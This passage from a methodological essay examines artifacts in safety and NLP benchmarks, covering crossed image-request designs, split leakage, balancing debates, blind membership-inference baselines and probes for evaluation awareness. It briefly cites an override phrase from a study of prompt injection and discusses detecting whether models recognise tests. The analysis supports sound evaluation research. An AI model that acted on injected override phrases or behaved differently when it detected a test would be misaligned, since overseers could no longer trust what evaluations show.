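
The 198 pairs also look like a good benchmark of joint understanding, because no rule about photographs alone can solve them and the complete probes do well. Zhang and colleagues tested the other half of the input by replacing each photograph with a plain gray canvas of the same size and training new probes.

At the second of the four depths, the gray-canvas probe for Qwen3-VL-8B had an AUROC of 0.9645, compared with 0.9390 for the probe that received the photograph. For SmolVLM2-2.2B, the figures were 0.9360 and 0.9066. At the deepest layer tested in Qwen3-VL-8B, the gray-canvas probe reached 0.9846. The photographs did not measurably improve AUROC at any depth, though the gray canvas's apparent advantage was within the margin of error in three of the eight cases.

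As in the hypothesis-only result, a classifier needs only the request, because the requests in a pair share a photograph and only the request can determine the label. The gray-canvas probes still scored 0.9760 and 0.9731 on the 133 pairs that contained none of 80 hazard-related terms, so obvious danger words don't fully explain the result. Zhang and colleagues attribute these scores to differences in sentence structure and in what the requests refer to. Some of those differences may be legitimate signs of harmful intent, which is part of the content in this task. The result therefore shows that the photograph is unnecessary, but not that the probes rely on superficial wording.

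### Crossing scenes with requests

Removing both single cues requires a design in which each photograph appears with different requests and each request with different photographs. Zhang and colleagues built one from the 300 chat cases in MSSBench. Each case supplies a safe scene, a hazardous scene and two action requests that are unsafe only in the hazardous scene. They added observation requests, which only ask for a description of the picture, and crossed them with the scenes. With a dish of food as the example, one group looks like this:

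| | Asks for a description | Asks how to serve the dish |
|---|---|---|
| **Fresh food** | Safe | Safe |
| **Spoiled food** | Safe | Unsafe |

There are 600 such groups, or 2,400 items, and a quarter of the items are unsafe.

An image-only rule gives both items in a row the same score. The best it can do is to score spoiled food above fresh food. The unsafe item then ties with the request to describe the spoiled dish and beats both items with fresh food. With ties counting half, it wins

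(½ + 1 + 1) / 3 = 2.5 / 3 = 5/6 ≈ 0.833

of its comparisons within the group. The limit also holds when the groups are pooled. The 600 unsafe items use the same hazardous photographs as 600 of the safe items, so an image-only rule gives the two sets identical scores and its AUROC between them is exactly 0.5. Against the 1,200 items with safe scenes, it can at most be perfect. The pooled AUROC therefore cannot exceed (600 × 0.5 + 1,200 × 1) / 1,800, which is again 5/6.

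The same argument applies to a request-only rule, with columns in place of rows. The unsafe item scores the same as the request to serve fresh food and higher than the two requests for a description.

The request-only probes reached a pooled AUROC of 0.83 without any picture, a score that would look respectable in most papers. Zhang and colleagues therefore emphasise a stricter measure, the share of groups in which a probe scores the unsafe item highest. A single-cue rule always leaves the unsafe item tied for first place with one other, so it can't exceed 0.5. Random scores would give 0.25.

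| Input to the probe | Qwen3-VL-8B | SmolVLM2-2.2B |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.468 | 0.433 |
| Request only | 0.486 | 0.500 |
| Both, encoded together | 0.958 | 0.930 |
| Both, encoded separately and joined | 0.930 | 0.859 |

At the second depth, the probes that received both halves also distinguished the two scenes when the request was fixed, with AUROCs of 0.9577 and 0.9366, which no request-only rule can do. When the scene was fixed and the request varied, they scored 1.0000 and 0.9859, so most of the remaining errors come from distinguishing the scenes.

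The share depends a good deal on which layer is probed. At the deepest layer tested, it fell from 0.930 to 0.556 for SmolVLM2-2.2B, barely above the limit for a single cue, and to 0.831 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Someone who had probed only that layer of the smaller model might have concluded that it hardly combined the two halves.

### Why two separate signals are enough

The last row of the table shows that high scores alone don't prove that the model combines the image and the request. Zhang and colleagues ran the model once with the image and no real request, and once with the request and a gray canvas. They then joined the two lists of activations and trained a linear probe on the result. Although the model never processed the image and request together, the probe still ranked the unsafe item first in 93.0% and 85.9% of groups.

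A linear probe can do this by adding up scores for separate properties. If it gives one point for a hazardous scene and one point for an action request, the four items in a group score 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the unsafe item ranks highest. The probe has to detect each property but not how they relate, so it would also give two points to a hazardous kitchen paired with an action request about a bicycle.

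Encoding the two together added 2.8 percentage points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 7.1 for SmolVLM2-2.2B. The gain for Qwen3-VL-8B could be chance, because the result without joint encoding lies within the statistical interval around the result with it. Zhang and colleagues claim only that the activations contain information about both halves, not that the models fuse the two or that either model would answer such requests safely.

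An additive rule can also succeed by combining two cues that have nothing to do with danger. The observation requests come from a bank of eight sentences, so a probe can identify an action request as any sentence outside that bank. The hazardous scenes still come from MSSBench, whose unsafe photographs are usually larger than its safe ones. A rule could give two points to any request outside the bank and one point to any photograph over 640 pixels. This rule would rank the unsafe item first in about 82% of groups, counting ties as half, based on the counts reported for MSSBench's original files.

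This calculation shows that a rule combining two cues can score well above 0.5 even when no single cue can. It does not show that the probes follow such a rule, and resizing the photographs could hide their original dimensions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the risk from the fixed sentences but have not tested their probes on new ones. A baseline for the crossed design should therefore combine a residue of the image with a residue of the request, instead of testing each alone.

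### One photograph on both sides of the split

Items in a crossed design share material, which makes them harder to divide into training and test sets. Zhang and colleagues at first divided the benchmarks by request, keeping items with the same wording together. On MSSBench, 702 of the 1,200 items (58.5%) still shared a photograph with an item on another side of the split, compared with 2.0% on VSCBench.

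Each MSSBench photograph always has the same label, so a classifier can label it correctly by recognising the file, without interpreting the scene. The 578 files all have different sizes in bytes, and a table matching sizes to labels was 100% accurate. After Zhang and colleagues converted every picture to the same dimensions, a new table was still 99.83% accurate. According to their supplement, this test kept each image on one side of the split, but a table of unique sizes could not work under that condition, so the same photographs must have appeared on both sides.

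The leak changed which method did better. With the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, a probe on Qwen3-VL-8B caught 88.0% of the unsafe MSSBench items when the data were split by request. A second method, which ran the model again with a safety instruction and probed that pass, caught 76.1%. When no photograph could appear on both sides of the split, the first method caught 29.9% and the second caught 55.8%.

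On the same-image pairs, leakage lowers the score instead of raising it. A split by request can put the harmful request for a photograph in the training set and the benign one in the test set. A probe that has learned to label the photograph harmful will then misclassify the benign request. Image-only probes for Qwen3-VL-8B had AUROCs between 0.11 and 0.29 under this split. An AUROC far below 0.5 therefore suggests that paired items may have been separated, not that leakage is absent.

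Keeping each pair together is enough when pairs have nothing in common. In the crossed set, one photograph can appear in several cases, so Zhang and colleagues linked all groups that shared a photograph and kept each linked set whole. The 600 groups formed 278 linked sets.

### What crossing costs

Careful counterparts take time to make. For Hateful Memes, Facebook's team reduced more than a million images to about 46,000 candidate memes, then had trained annotators rebuild memes on licensed stock photographs. The annotators spent an average of 27 minutes on each meme in the final set.

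A model that does well on Facebook's balanced set of memes could still do poorly on ordinary ones. In *Memes in the Wild*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) took models trained on Facebook's set and tested them on hateful and harmless memes collected from Pinterest. The Pinterest memes were more varied, and included screenshots of conversations and text on a plain background. Facebook's set supplies the caption text, but software had to extract the captions from the Pinterest images, and its errors made the multimodal models less accurate.

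A text-only prompt has no photograph to hold constant, so a builder has to change the prompt's meaning while preserving its other features. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) wrote 18 test items, 16 of them in eight pairs, to examine how language models treat instructions in different contexts, for example whether "ignore the previous instruction" is a command or a quotation. Reynolds acknowledges that the pairs do not hold every other feature fixed, and that the set lacks placebo edits, which should leave the answer unchanged.

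Even loose pairs can be scored more strictly, by giving credit only when a model succeeds on both halves. In Reynolds's pilot, models fully succeeded on 36 of 54 individual attempts, but completed both halves of a pair in only 12 of 24 cases. A model that treated every such phrase as a command could get half of the items in these pairs right without completing any pair.

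## What a high or low baseline does and does not prove

A null-input baseline alone can't prove that a benchmark is clean when the baseline is at chance, or that classifiers ignore the content when the baseline is high. Both conclusions depend on further assumptions that can be false.

### When the baseline is at chance

The argument for a clean benchmark has four steps:

1. If the benchmark has an artifact, the residue predicts the label.
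2. If the residue predicts the label, a classifier trained on the residue scores above chance.
3. The classifier scored at chance.
4. Therefore the benchmark has no artifact.

An invented benchmark shows how this can go wrong. It has 1,000 prompts. Half open with a role-play template and half with a plain greeting, and half of each group contain the word "kindly". Through some accident of collection, the labels came out like this:

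| | Contains "kindly" | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Role-play opening** | 250 harmless | 250 harmful |
| **Plain opening** | 250 harmful | 250 harmless |

A prompt is harmful if it has exactly one of the two cues, so the label is their exclusive-or. A classifier given only the opening or only the word is right 50% of the time, because each cue is equally common among harmful and harmless prompts and so carries 0 bits of information about the label on its own. Together the cues carry 1 bit, so a classifier given both can be right 100% of the time without using the requests themselves.

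An experimenter who tested each cue separately would get chance results both times and might conclude that the benchmark is clean. Testing the cues together would help only if the model could represent how they combine. Logistic regression adds a separate weight for each cue, so it cannot represent "one but not both", and its best fit gives every prompt a probability of 0.5. A decision tree with two levels of splits labels every prompt correctly.

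The two cues can also sit on opposite sides of the boundary between residue and content. Feng and colleagues built two versions of SNLI to show what happens then. For the first, they made three copies of each item, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model receives the same sentence with three different labels, so it can't beat one in three, while a model given both sentences can simply read off the answer. A premise-only baseline would expose this trick, so the second version hides the label in a pair of code words, one in each sentence:

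| Code word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word alone helps predict the label. If the dataset consists of just these nine combinations, both partial-input baselines score at chance, but a full-input model can label every example correctly.

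Nobody would build such a dataset by accident, so Feng and colleagues also looked for a combined cue in the real SNLI. They gave a BERT model the hypothesis and the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy rose from 70.10% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items the hypothesis-only model got wrong. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the hypothesis-only model predicted entailment. Adding the word "camera" changed the prediction to contradiction, which is correct, apparently because the training data contains similar pairs in which someone smiles at a camera. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra noun looks useless to a person. The cue may partly reflect common sense, since people do tend to smile at cameras, but a single noun is still far less than the premise was supposed to contribute.

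Word overlap is another cue that a hypothesis-only baseline cannot detect. Hypotheses that repeat most of the premise's words tend to follow from it, but measuring the overlap requires both sentences. A safety benchmark would have a similar problem if its harmful answers repeated the request's wording and its harmless ones did not, because neither a request-only nor an answer-only baseline could detect the overlap.

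The second step of the argument fails when the baseline classifier is too weak. In the speech experiments, one network given only silence did worse than a single number, while another found a strong signal in the same recordings. The scoring method can matter too. Brown and colleagues reported a 0.7-point loss on MMMU when they scored the probability of the correct option, but a 5.4-point gain when they counted correct answers. A low baseline therefore supports only the narrow claim that one family of classifiers, with a certain amount of training data, found little in one residue.

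A low baseline does not prove that a benchmark is free of artifacts. The wrong answers in SWAG, a multiple-choice test of common sense, were chosen to defeat a set of simple classifiers, including some that saw only part of the input. BERT, a much stronger model with access to the full input, then solved the test easily. It may have used common sense or artifacts that the simpler classifiers had missed.

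### When the baseline is high

The opposite argument also has four steps:

1. The residue predicts the label and contains none of the content.
2. Training teaches a classifier to use whatever predicts the label.
3. A classifier that uses the residue does not need the content.
4. Therefore classifiers trained on the benchmark ignore the content.

The third step is the weakest. Unless the residue predicts every label, a classifier can still score higher by using the content of the items that the residue gets wrong.

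Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether this happens. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on SNLI. Its accuracy was 70% with hypotheses alone and 91% with both sentences. They then picked test items that seemed easily solvable by shortcut, because either the hypothesis-only model or a word-counting model given both sentences had labelled them correctly. In 300 of these, one author rewrote the premise so that the unchanged hypothesis needed a different label. For example, one hypothesis describes a little girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise contradicts it because she is walking an ox through a green field. In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. The second author labelled the edited pairs without seeing the old or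 intended labels, and the two agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

A model that relied on the hypothesis would usually keep its old answer, which was now wrong. Srikanth and Rudinger ran the full-input RoBERTa on the edited items without retraining it, and its accuracy depended on how the label had changed:

| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
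|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

RoBERTa's average accuracy was 73%, compared with 16% for the word-counting model. A repeat of the experiment on 300 items from a related task, in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, gave accuracies of 75% to 76%. So RoBERTa was using the rest of the input most of the time, although the hypothesis alone would have been enough to answer many of the training items correctly.

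Srikanth and Rudinger describe accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was 42% for items that changed from neutral to entailment. Perhaps the hypotheses in that group still had features typical of neutral ones, or those edits were harder to follow. Most of the other figures are also well below the 91% on ordinary items, so the shortcut may have had some influence throughout. Their conclusion allows for this by calling strong partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", which show that a model might be ignoring the context but cannot prove that it is.

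Other tests have found heavier reliance on a cue. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, looked at sentence pairs with high word overlap in which the hypothesis does not follow from the premise. They took these pairs from HANS, a test set written to catch models that rely on overlap, and from the ordinary development set of MNLI (also called MultiNLI), the dataset they had trained the models on.

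| Model | Accuracy on the HANS pairs | Accuracy on the MNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2% | 93.6% |

The first column suggests that BERT-base does little more than count shared words, while the second suggests that it seldom relies on them. Joshi and colleagues point out that HANS also requires understanding passive sentences and words such as "probably", in constructions that are rare in MNLI, so unfamiliar grammar could explain part of the drop. The two models also differ greatly despite learning from the same data, so a baseline computed from that data could not have predicted the difference.

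The first step of the argument can also fail, because a capable model may reconstruct the missing content from what remains. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 large language models the answer options from three multiple-choice benchmarks without the questions. All 12 models beat random guessing, and GPT-5 chose correctly 55.7% of the time on ARC, a set of school science questions.

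Balepur and colleagues then read 180 explanations that three of the models wrote on ARC. In some, the model used a shallow trick, such as picking the "messiest" number. More often, it recalled relevant facts, eliminated false options or tried to work out the missing question. When an explanation included a guess at the question, the guess matched the real one 83% of the time if the model chose the right answer and 9% of the time if it chose the wrong one. A written explanation may not reflect how a model made its choice, and the models could have seen some of the questions in training. But if the explanations are even roughly accurate, part of a high choices-only score comes from skills that the benchmark is supposed to test.

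One case from Balepur and colleagues, by contrast, shows a true artifact. The options for a question about demonstrating an exothermic reaction were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When they replaced the engine with a gas stove, an equally good answer, the model no longer chose correctly.

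The same ambiguity can affect a frozen ablation on a safety benchmark. If a jailbreak's wrapper contains a promise of a recipe that the police can't trace, a language model can guess a good deal about the deleted request. Its score on the wrapper would then partly reflect content that the removal map left behind.

### The items that the baseline gets wrong

The most informative items are those on which the residue misleads. Suppose a null-input baseline is right on 900 of a benchmark's 1,000 items, and three classifiers each score 90% overall:

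| Classifier | Right on the baseline's 900 | Right on the other 100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the baseline | 900 | 0 | 90% |
| Mostly follows the residue | 880 | 20 | 90% |
| Reads the content | 810 | 90 | 90% |

The three classifiers have identical overall scores, but their accuracy on the last 100 items is 0%, 20% and 90%. A sample of 100 is enough to tell them apart, because chance would shift the 20% figure by only about 8 points in either direction.

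Wrong labels matter more in this group than in the benchmark as a whole. If 20 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the residue, about 18 of them will fall on items the baseline would otherwise have gotten right. Those 18 items then count as misses and make up nearly a fifth of the 100 the baseline gets wrong, so a classifier that judged every request perfectly would score only about 82% on this group. Someone should therefore check these labels by hand before treating a modest score as evidence of a shortcut.

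### Subtracting the baseline

It is tempting to subtract the baseline from a classifier's score and call the remainder understanding. In the example above, this gives 0 points to all three classifiers, including the one that reads the content. The reason is that

classifier's score − baseline = share that only the classifier gets right − share that only the baseline gets right

Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from a classifier's cancels out the items that both get right. For the classifier that reads the content, 90 of the 1,000 items are ones only it gets right and 90 are ones only the baseline gets right, so the difference is zero. Even a perfect reader, which judged all 1,000 requests by their content, would be credited with only 10 points. The content and the residue point to the same answer on most items, and subtraction assigns all of that overlap to the residue.

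Subtracting a baseline score can also overstate how much a classifier understands. In the exclusive-or benchmark, a classifier that uses both cues scores 100%, and a baseline that uses either cue alone scores 50%. The classifier gains the other 50 points by combining the cues, which requires no understanding.

Measuring in bits makes it clearer what the difference means. If *R* is the residue and *C* the content, then

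I(*Y*; *C* | *R*) = I(*Y*; *C*, *R*) − I(*Y*; *R*)

The left side is the information the content adds about the label for someone who already knows the residue. It is zero whenever the residue completely determines the label, even if the content alone would also determine it.

Brown and colleagues use a difference of this kind, the gap between a model's scores with and without video. Fine-tuning LLaVA-Video-7B on VSI-Bench's templates widened this gap by only 1.6 points on the full benchmark (from 10.8 to 12.4), but by 5.7 points on the pruned version (from 11.0 to 16.7). The training was the same, but the pruned version has fewer questions that the model can answer without the video, and better visual ability does not widen the gap on those questions. Pruning also changed the mix of questions, removing 85.7% of one type and 2.3% of another, which may explain part of the difference between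 the two results. Brown and colleagues treat the gap as secondary evidence and put more weight on the fall in the blind score.

A paper can avoid the problem by reporting the baseline beside the full score, along with the classifier's accuracy on the items the baseline gets wrong. Another option is to remove the cue from complete inputs, as letterboxing did for image size.

### Whether to balance the cues away

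A benchmark builder who finds a high baseline can remove the items whose labels are predictable from what is left of the input, or add items until the cue no longer predicts the label. Researchers disagree about how far to take this.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position. They propose that in a test of language understanding, no single feature should predict the label. With two equally common labels, this means

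P(*y* = 1 | *x*ᵢ = 1) = 0.5

for every feature *xᵢ*, such as the presence of a particular word. The rule covers even the word "amazing" in film reviews. Reviews that contain it are usually positive, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, and judges the whole review. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system built only to rate reviews accurately should exploit the correlation. Their rule is for tests of whether a system understands.

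They also model how correlations get into a dataset. Imagine a writer who considers balanced examples but, whenever a word appears with the "wrong" label, discards the example with probability *r*. In the finished dataset, the word goes with the "right" label in a proportion 1/(2 − *r*) of cases, which is two thirds if the writer discards half of the offending examples. The size of the dataset does not appear in this expression, so a larger dataset has the same bias. A word that appears *n* times has a suspicious correlation if its proportion exceeds

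½ + *z* / (2√*n*)

where *z* sets how strict the test is. With *z* = 3, the limit is 65% for a word that appears 100 times and 51.5% for one that appears 10,000 times.

On SNLI, with the formula adjusted for three labels, the test flags a very large number of words, including ordinary ones such as "for", "to" and "near". Gardner and colleagues then gave a trained model single words with no other text. Strongly correlated words raised the probability of the matching label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than weakly correlated ones. One-word inputs are unnatural, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, so the effect could differ in full sentences.

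Their analysis also suggests that people who edit items to balance a dataset should change the label in about half of their edits. In one set of edited reading questions, edits to a typical word changed the label 43% of the time, and the edited questions lacked nearly all of the suspicious correlations found in the originals. In a set of edited film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many suspicious correlations as the originals.

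Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that this reasoning undermines itself when extended. If single words can mislead, so can pairs of words. Their toy dataset has two positive phrases, "very good" and "not bad", and two negative ones, "very bad" and "not good". Each of the four words appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model could still memorise the phrases without learning what "not" does, and would then misjudge "not very good".

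Balancing the pairs as well would mean labelling "very good" negative as often as positive, which would leave nothing to learn. The phrases have the same exclusive-or structure as the invented benchmark with "kindly". That structure comes from the meaning of the phrases but was an accident in the benchmark, and statistics alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove every false cue and keep the true ones.

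They also doubt that complete balancing is desirable. Much of what people know consists of defaults that they use when context is incomplete, for instance that someone who receives a gift is probably pleased. A model trained on data without such correlations would have no defaults to fall back on. They make an exception for social biases, which they want models to unlearn. As alternatives to balancing, they suggest models that can decline to answer, less fine-tuning on large datasets, and training data with more negation, sarcasm and metaphor. They accept that balancing removes some false cues and can improve performance on new data.

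Separating training data from test data resolves part of the disagreement. The argument about defaults concerns what a model should learn, and a guard model probably should learn that a request mentioning a bomb is more often dangerous than one mentioning a cake. Including harmless requests about bombs in the test set is a sensible way to find out whether the model has learned anything more than that.

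Two replies question whether correlation is the right criterion. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, distinguishes whether a feature predicts the label from whether changing the feature would change the label, which the strict rule treats as the same property. If reviewers happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" would not make the review negative. Conversely, negation could be equally common in positive and negative reviews and so predict nothing, even though adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning. Eisenstein concludes that identifying the correlations that matter requires knowledge of the task.

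Joshi and colleagues reach a similar view and test its consequences. They distinguish features that are irrelevant to the label, such as a director's name in a film review, from features that are necessary but not sufficient, such as the word "not". They balanced MNLI training data so that one feature of each kind did not predict the label. The irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks they added to the end of some hypotheses, and the necessary one was word overlap. A model trained only on items with the exclamation marks did about as well on items without them. Despite the balancing, a model trained only on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, especially when the hypothesis followed from the premise. Deleting the exclamation-mark feature from the model's internal representation did little harm, while deleting the overlap feature lowered accuracy sharply.

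By this standard, a builder can safely balance a role-play template in a benchmark that labels requests, because changing the template doesn't change how harmful the request is. But replacing the word "bomb" with "cake" does change the label. Balancing "bomb" would require harmless requests about bombs, and enough of them for a classifier to learn what makes them harmless.

Balancing has had mixed results even for a cue that looks irrelevant. *When More is Less* (2023) studied models trained on medical data from two hospitals. If a disease is more common at one hospital, a model can use signs of the hospital as a cue for the diagnosis. Equalising the disease rates often, but not always, improved performance on the worst-served group of patients. One drawback was that balancing discarded data, and it helped more consistently when the balanced and unbalanced training sets were the same size.

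*Fighting Bias with Bias* (2023) recommends the opposite of filtering, because models trained on filtered data may still rely on the remaining biases, which are harder to see. It proposes training mostly on items that follow the cue and testing on items that contradict it. In the 1,000-item example, this would mean training on the 900 items that the baseline gets right and testing on the other 100, where a classifier that had learned only the cue would score zero.

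## When the task itself ties the label to a confound

If most harmful prompts in a benchmark open with the same role-play template, its builder can collect harmful prompts without it. But for some cues, collecting more items doesn't help. Suppose the task is to identify which texts a language model was trained on. A text written after training ended cannot be one of them, so a late date determines the label in every sample.

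### Artifacts, legitimate cues and structural confounds

An experimenter who suspects that a cue is a confound can change only that cue in a few items and ask someone who knows the labelling policy for the correct labels. If the label changes, as it does when "cake" replaces "bomb", the cue is a legitimate part of the task, and reacting to it is a crude way of doing part of that task. If a baseline scores well by using such words, the removal map did not remove all of the content.

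If the label stays the same, the next step is to look for an item with the same cue and the opposite label. Harmful prompts without the template are easy to find, and so are harmless ones with it, so the template is an artifact. The requests that predict the label in HoliSafe are artifacts too, because a builder could pair each request with both a safe and an unsafe image. To confirm this, the builder adds the missing items and retrains the null-input baseline, whose performance should then fall to chance. Sampling can also balance a natural correlation, such as the one between waterbirds and water backgrounds, because landbirds sometimes stand beside lakes.

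The search for an opposite item fails when the confound is structural, because the task definition rules that item out. A web page with a planted instruction is always longer than its clean copy. A benchmark builder could pad some clean pages with harmless text, but a classifier tested on those would be separating malicious additions from harmless ones, which is a different task from separating altered pages from originals.

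| | Effect of changing only the cue | Item with the same cue and the opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate cue ("bomb" in a request for instructions) | The correct label changes | May or may not exist |
| Artifact (the role-play template) | The correct label stays the same | Exists, and a builder can collect it |
| Structural confound (the extra length of a page with planted text) | The label stays the same, or the item no longer belongs to the task | The definition rules it out |

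### Failure of overlap

Causal statistics has a name for the condition that structural confounds violate. Let π(*ρ*) be the probability that an item is harmful, given that its residue has the value *ρ*. A task has overlap if

0 < π(*ρ*) < 1 for every value *ρ* that occurs,

so that both labels can appear with every residue. A particular sample may fail this condition because someone collected it badly. A structural confound fails it in the task itself.

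When overlap holds, weights can cancel the residue's advantage. In the invented benchmark with the lopsided template, 450 of the 475 prompts with the template are harmful, and so are 50 of the 525 without it. If each harmless prompt gets the weight π/(1 − π), the 25 with the template count 18 times each and the 475 without it count about 0.105 times each. The weighted harmless prompts then split 450 with the template to 50 without, the same as the harmful ones, and the AUROC of the template rule falls from 0.925 to 0.5.

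The correction reduces precision because 25 of the 500 harmless prompts now carry nine tenths of the weight on the harmless side. By the usual formula, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², the 500 prompts give an effective sample size of only about 31. Without those 25, there would be no harmless prompts with the template to reweight. π would equal 1 for the template, and calculating the weight would require dividing by zero.

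When the residue determines the label completely, reweighting the items cannot distinguish a classifier that uses the content from one that uses the residue. Suppose each classifier correctly labels every item the task can produce. Weighted accuracy is the weight of the correctly labelled items divided by the total weight, so it equals 1 for both classifiers, whatever the weights. Matching cannot distinguish them either, because it is a special case of reweighting in which the discarded items get a weight of zero.

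Overlap often fails for only some residue values. The experimenter can then drop the items with those values and test on the rest, but the result does not apply to the dropped items.

### Dates in membership inference

Membership inference is the study of how to tell which texts a model was trained on. Texts from the training data are members and all others are non-members. A typical attack queries the model to measure how well it predicts a text, since models tend to better predict text they were trained on. The answer should therefore depend on the model's response, and the text alone is the residue.

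In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested "blind" classifiers, which use only the text and never query a model, on eight published evaluation sets. One set, WikiMIA, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages dated 2023 or later. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a rule that only looked for dates in the text identified 52.3% of the members, and a word-count classifier identified 94.7%. The best published attack, which did query a model, had identified 43.2%. On all eight sets, a blind classifier beat the best reported attack, sometimes narrowly.

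Overlap fails here on one side only. A text from after the cutoff cannot be a member, but an older text can be a non-member if the developer left it out. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) requires only one-sided overlap, meaning that every kind of text that occurs among the members must also be possible among the non-members. Its correction weights each non-member by π/(1 − π), where π is now the estimated probability that such a text is a member, so a text that is obviously too recent gets a weight near zero.

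To test the correction, they fine-tuned a small language model on half of a collection of Biden White House press-statement titles. An attack based on the model's loss separated the training titles from titles of the second Trump administration with an AUROC above 0.95. The same attack scored about 0.6 when the comparison titles came from the unused half of the Biden collection, which differs from the training half only by chance. Reweighting the Trump titles lowered the inflated score to about 0.6 too. The method's error bound grows without limit as π approaches 1 for any kind of member, the same instability as in the template example.

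Das and colleagues prefer to avoid the problem with randomised holdouts. If a developer splits one pool of text at random before training, date and every other property of the text are unrelated to membership, except by chance. The Pile, a public training collection, has an official test set of this kind. Das and colleagues call matching after the fact "highly brittle", and two of their cases show why. One evaluation set compared arXiv papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a term linked to a conference whose submission deadline fell that month. Another set matched old books from Project Gutenberg by publication date, but the site had changed the links in its prefaces from .htm to .html between the times the two groups of books were collected. A blind classifier caught 55.1% of the members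 in the Gutenberg set at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 18.8% for the best attack.

Careful matching can still work. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used a family of models whose training data is public. For each of nine kinds of text, they searched for members that matched the non-members in vocabulary and length, and in date and quality where possible. A blind word-count classifier then averaged an AUROC of 0.50, while the best attacks averaged 0.68, so some real signal remained. When they deliberately misaligned the two groups, the attacks' AUROCs changed by as much as 0.42.

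The matching limited what they could test. They left out four kinds of training text. Two of these were Wikipedia, for which they had no non-members from the same source, and arXiv papers, for which every candidate overlapped too much with the training data. The word-count result rules out only differences that word counts can detect.

Both remedies require the developer to disclose the training data, which developers of closed models often don't do. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) still reports results on WikiMIA. It acknowledges the shift in dates but notes that few other benchmarks exist for OpenAI's models.

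### Benchmarks that look like benchmarks

Researchers usually train probes for evaluation awareness on benchmark questions and chat logs, which differ in format as well as purpose. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Viliana Devbunova separated format from purpose by using prompts with all four combinations of context (evaluation or deployment) and format (benchmark or casual).

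The benchmark-style evaluation prompts were questions from three standard benchmarks, and the casual deployment prompts were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats. For the benchmark-style deployment prompts, a language model rewrote ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. For the casual evaluation prompts, Devbunova used the first turns of dialogues in MuTual, a reasoning benchmark.

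The standard probe was a logistic regression on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, trained only on the two groups that existed already, after matching their lengths. The paired probe trained on all four. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation, at one representative layer:

| Context | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
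| Evaluation | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's accuracy is about 51% when all four groups are weighted equally. It was nearly perfect on the two groups it was trained on, but it lost almost all of that accuracy when format no longer matched context. Length can't explain the failure, because the training groups had similar lengths and length would have done little to help the probe tell them apart. A formal tone can't explain it either. When the rewriting model made ShareGPT messages sound academic but kept them free-form, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation.

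The paired probe's accuracy is about 98% by the same calculation, and Devbunova concludes that it learned the context. But all the deployment prompts, including the rewritten ones, come from ShareGPT, and all the casual evaluation prompts come from MuTual. The probe could have scored well by recognising ShareGPT's topics, MuTual's style of dialogue or the shorter length of the MuTual turns, much as Fomin's probes could recognise source datasets. The first turn of a MuTual dialogue, without the question that follows it in the benchmark, may also contain nothing that marks it as a test. Testing the probe on casual evaluation prompts from a source absent from training would be a better check.

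Benchmarks are recognisable partly because of the format that makes them convenient. Automatic scoring works best with a fixed set of answers, so questions come with lettered options or a single numerical result. Each question has to make sense without an earlier conversation, and every question in a set follows the same template. People who want help have no reason to write this way. But a test doesn't have to use this format, since a tester can send a casual message. Format is therefore a confound that better sampling can remove, though the benchmark would be less convenient.

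The label is a harder problem because it depends on who sent the message, and a tester and a customer can send the same words. A model can only infer the sender from cues, and a multiple-choice layout is a reasonable one. A probe that detects the layout may be enough for a researcher who wants to know whether a model would behave differently on recognisable benchmarks, but it can't show whether the model recognises a disguised test. Devbunova ran both probes on the bare requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither classified any of them as evaluation.

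### An instruction to lie and the lie itself

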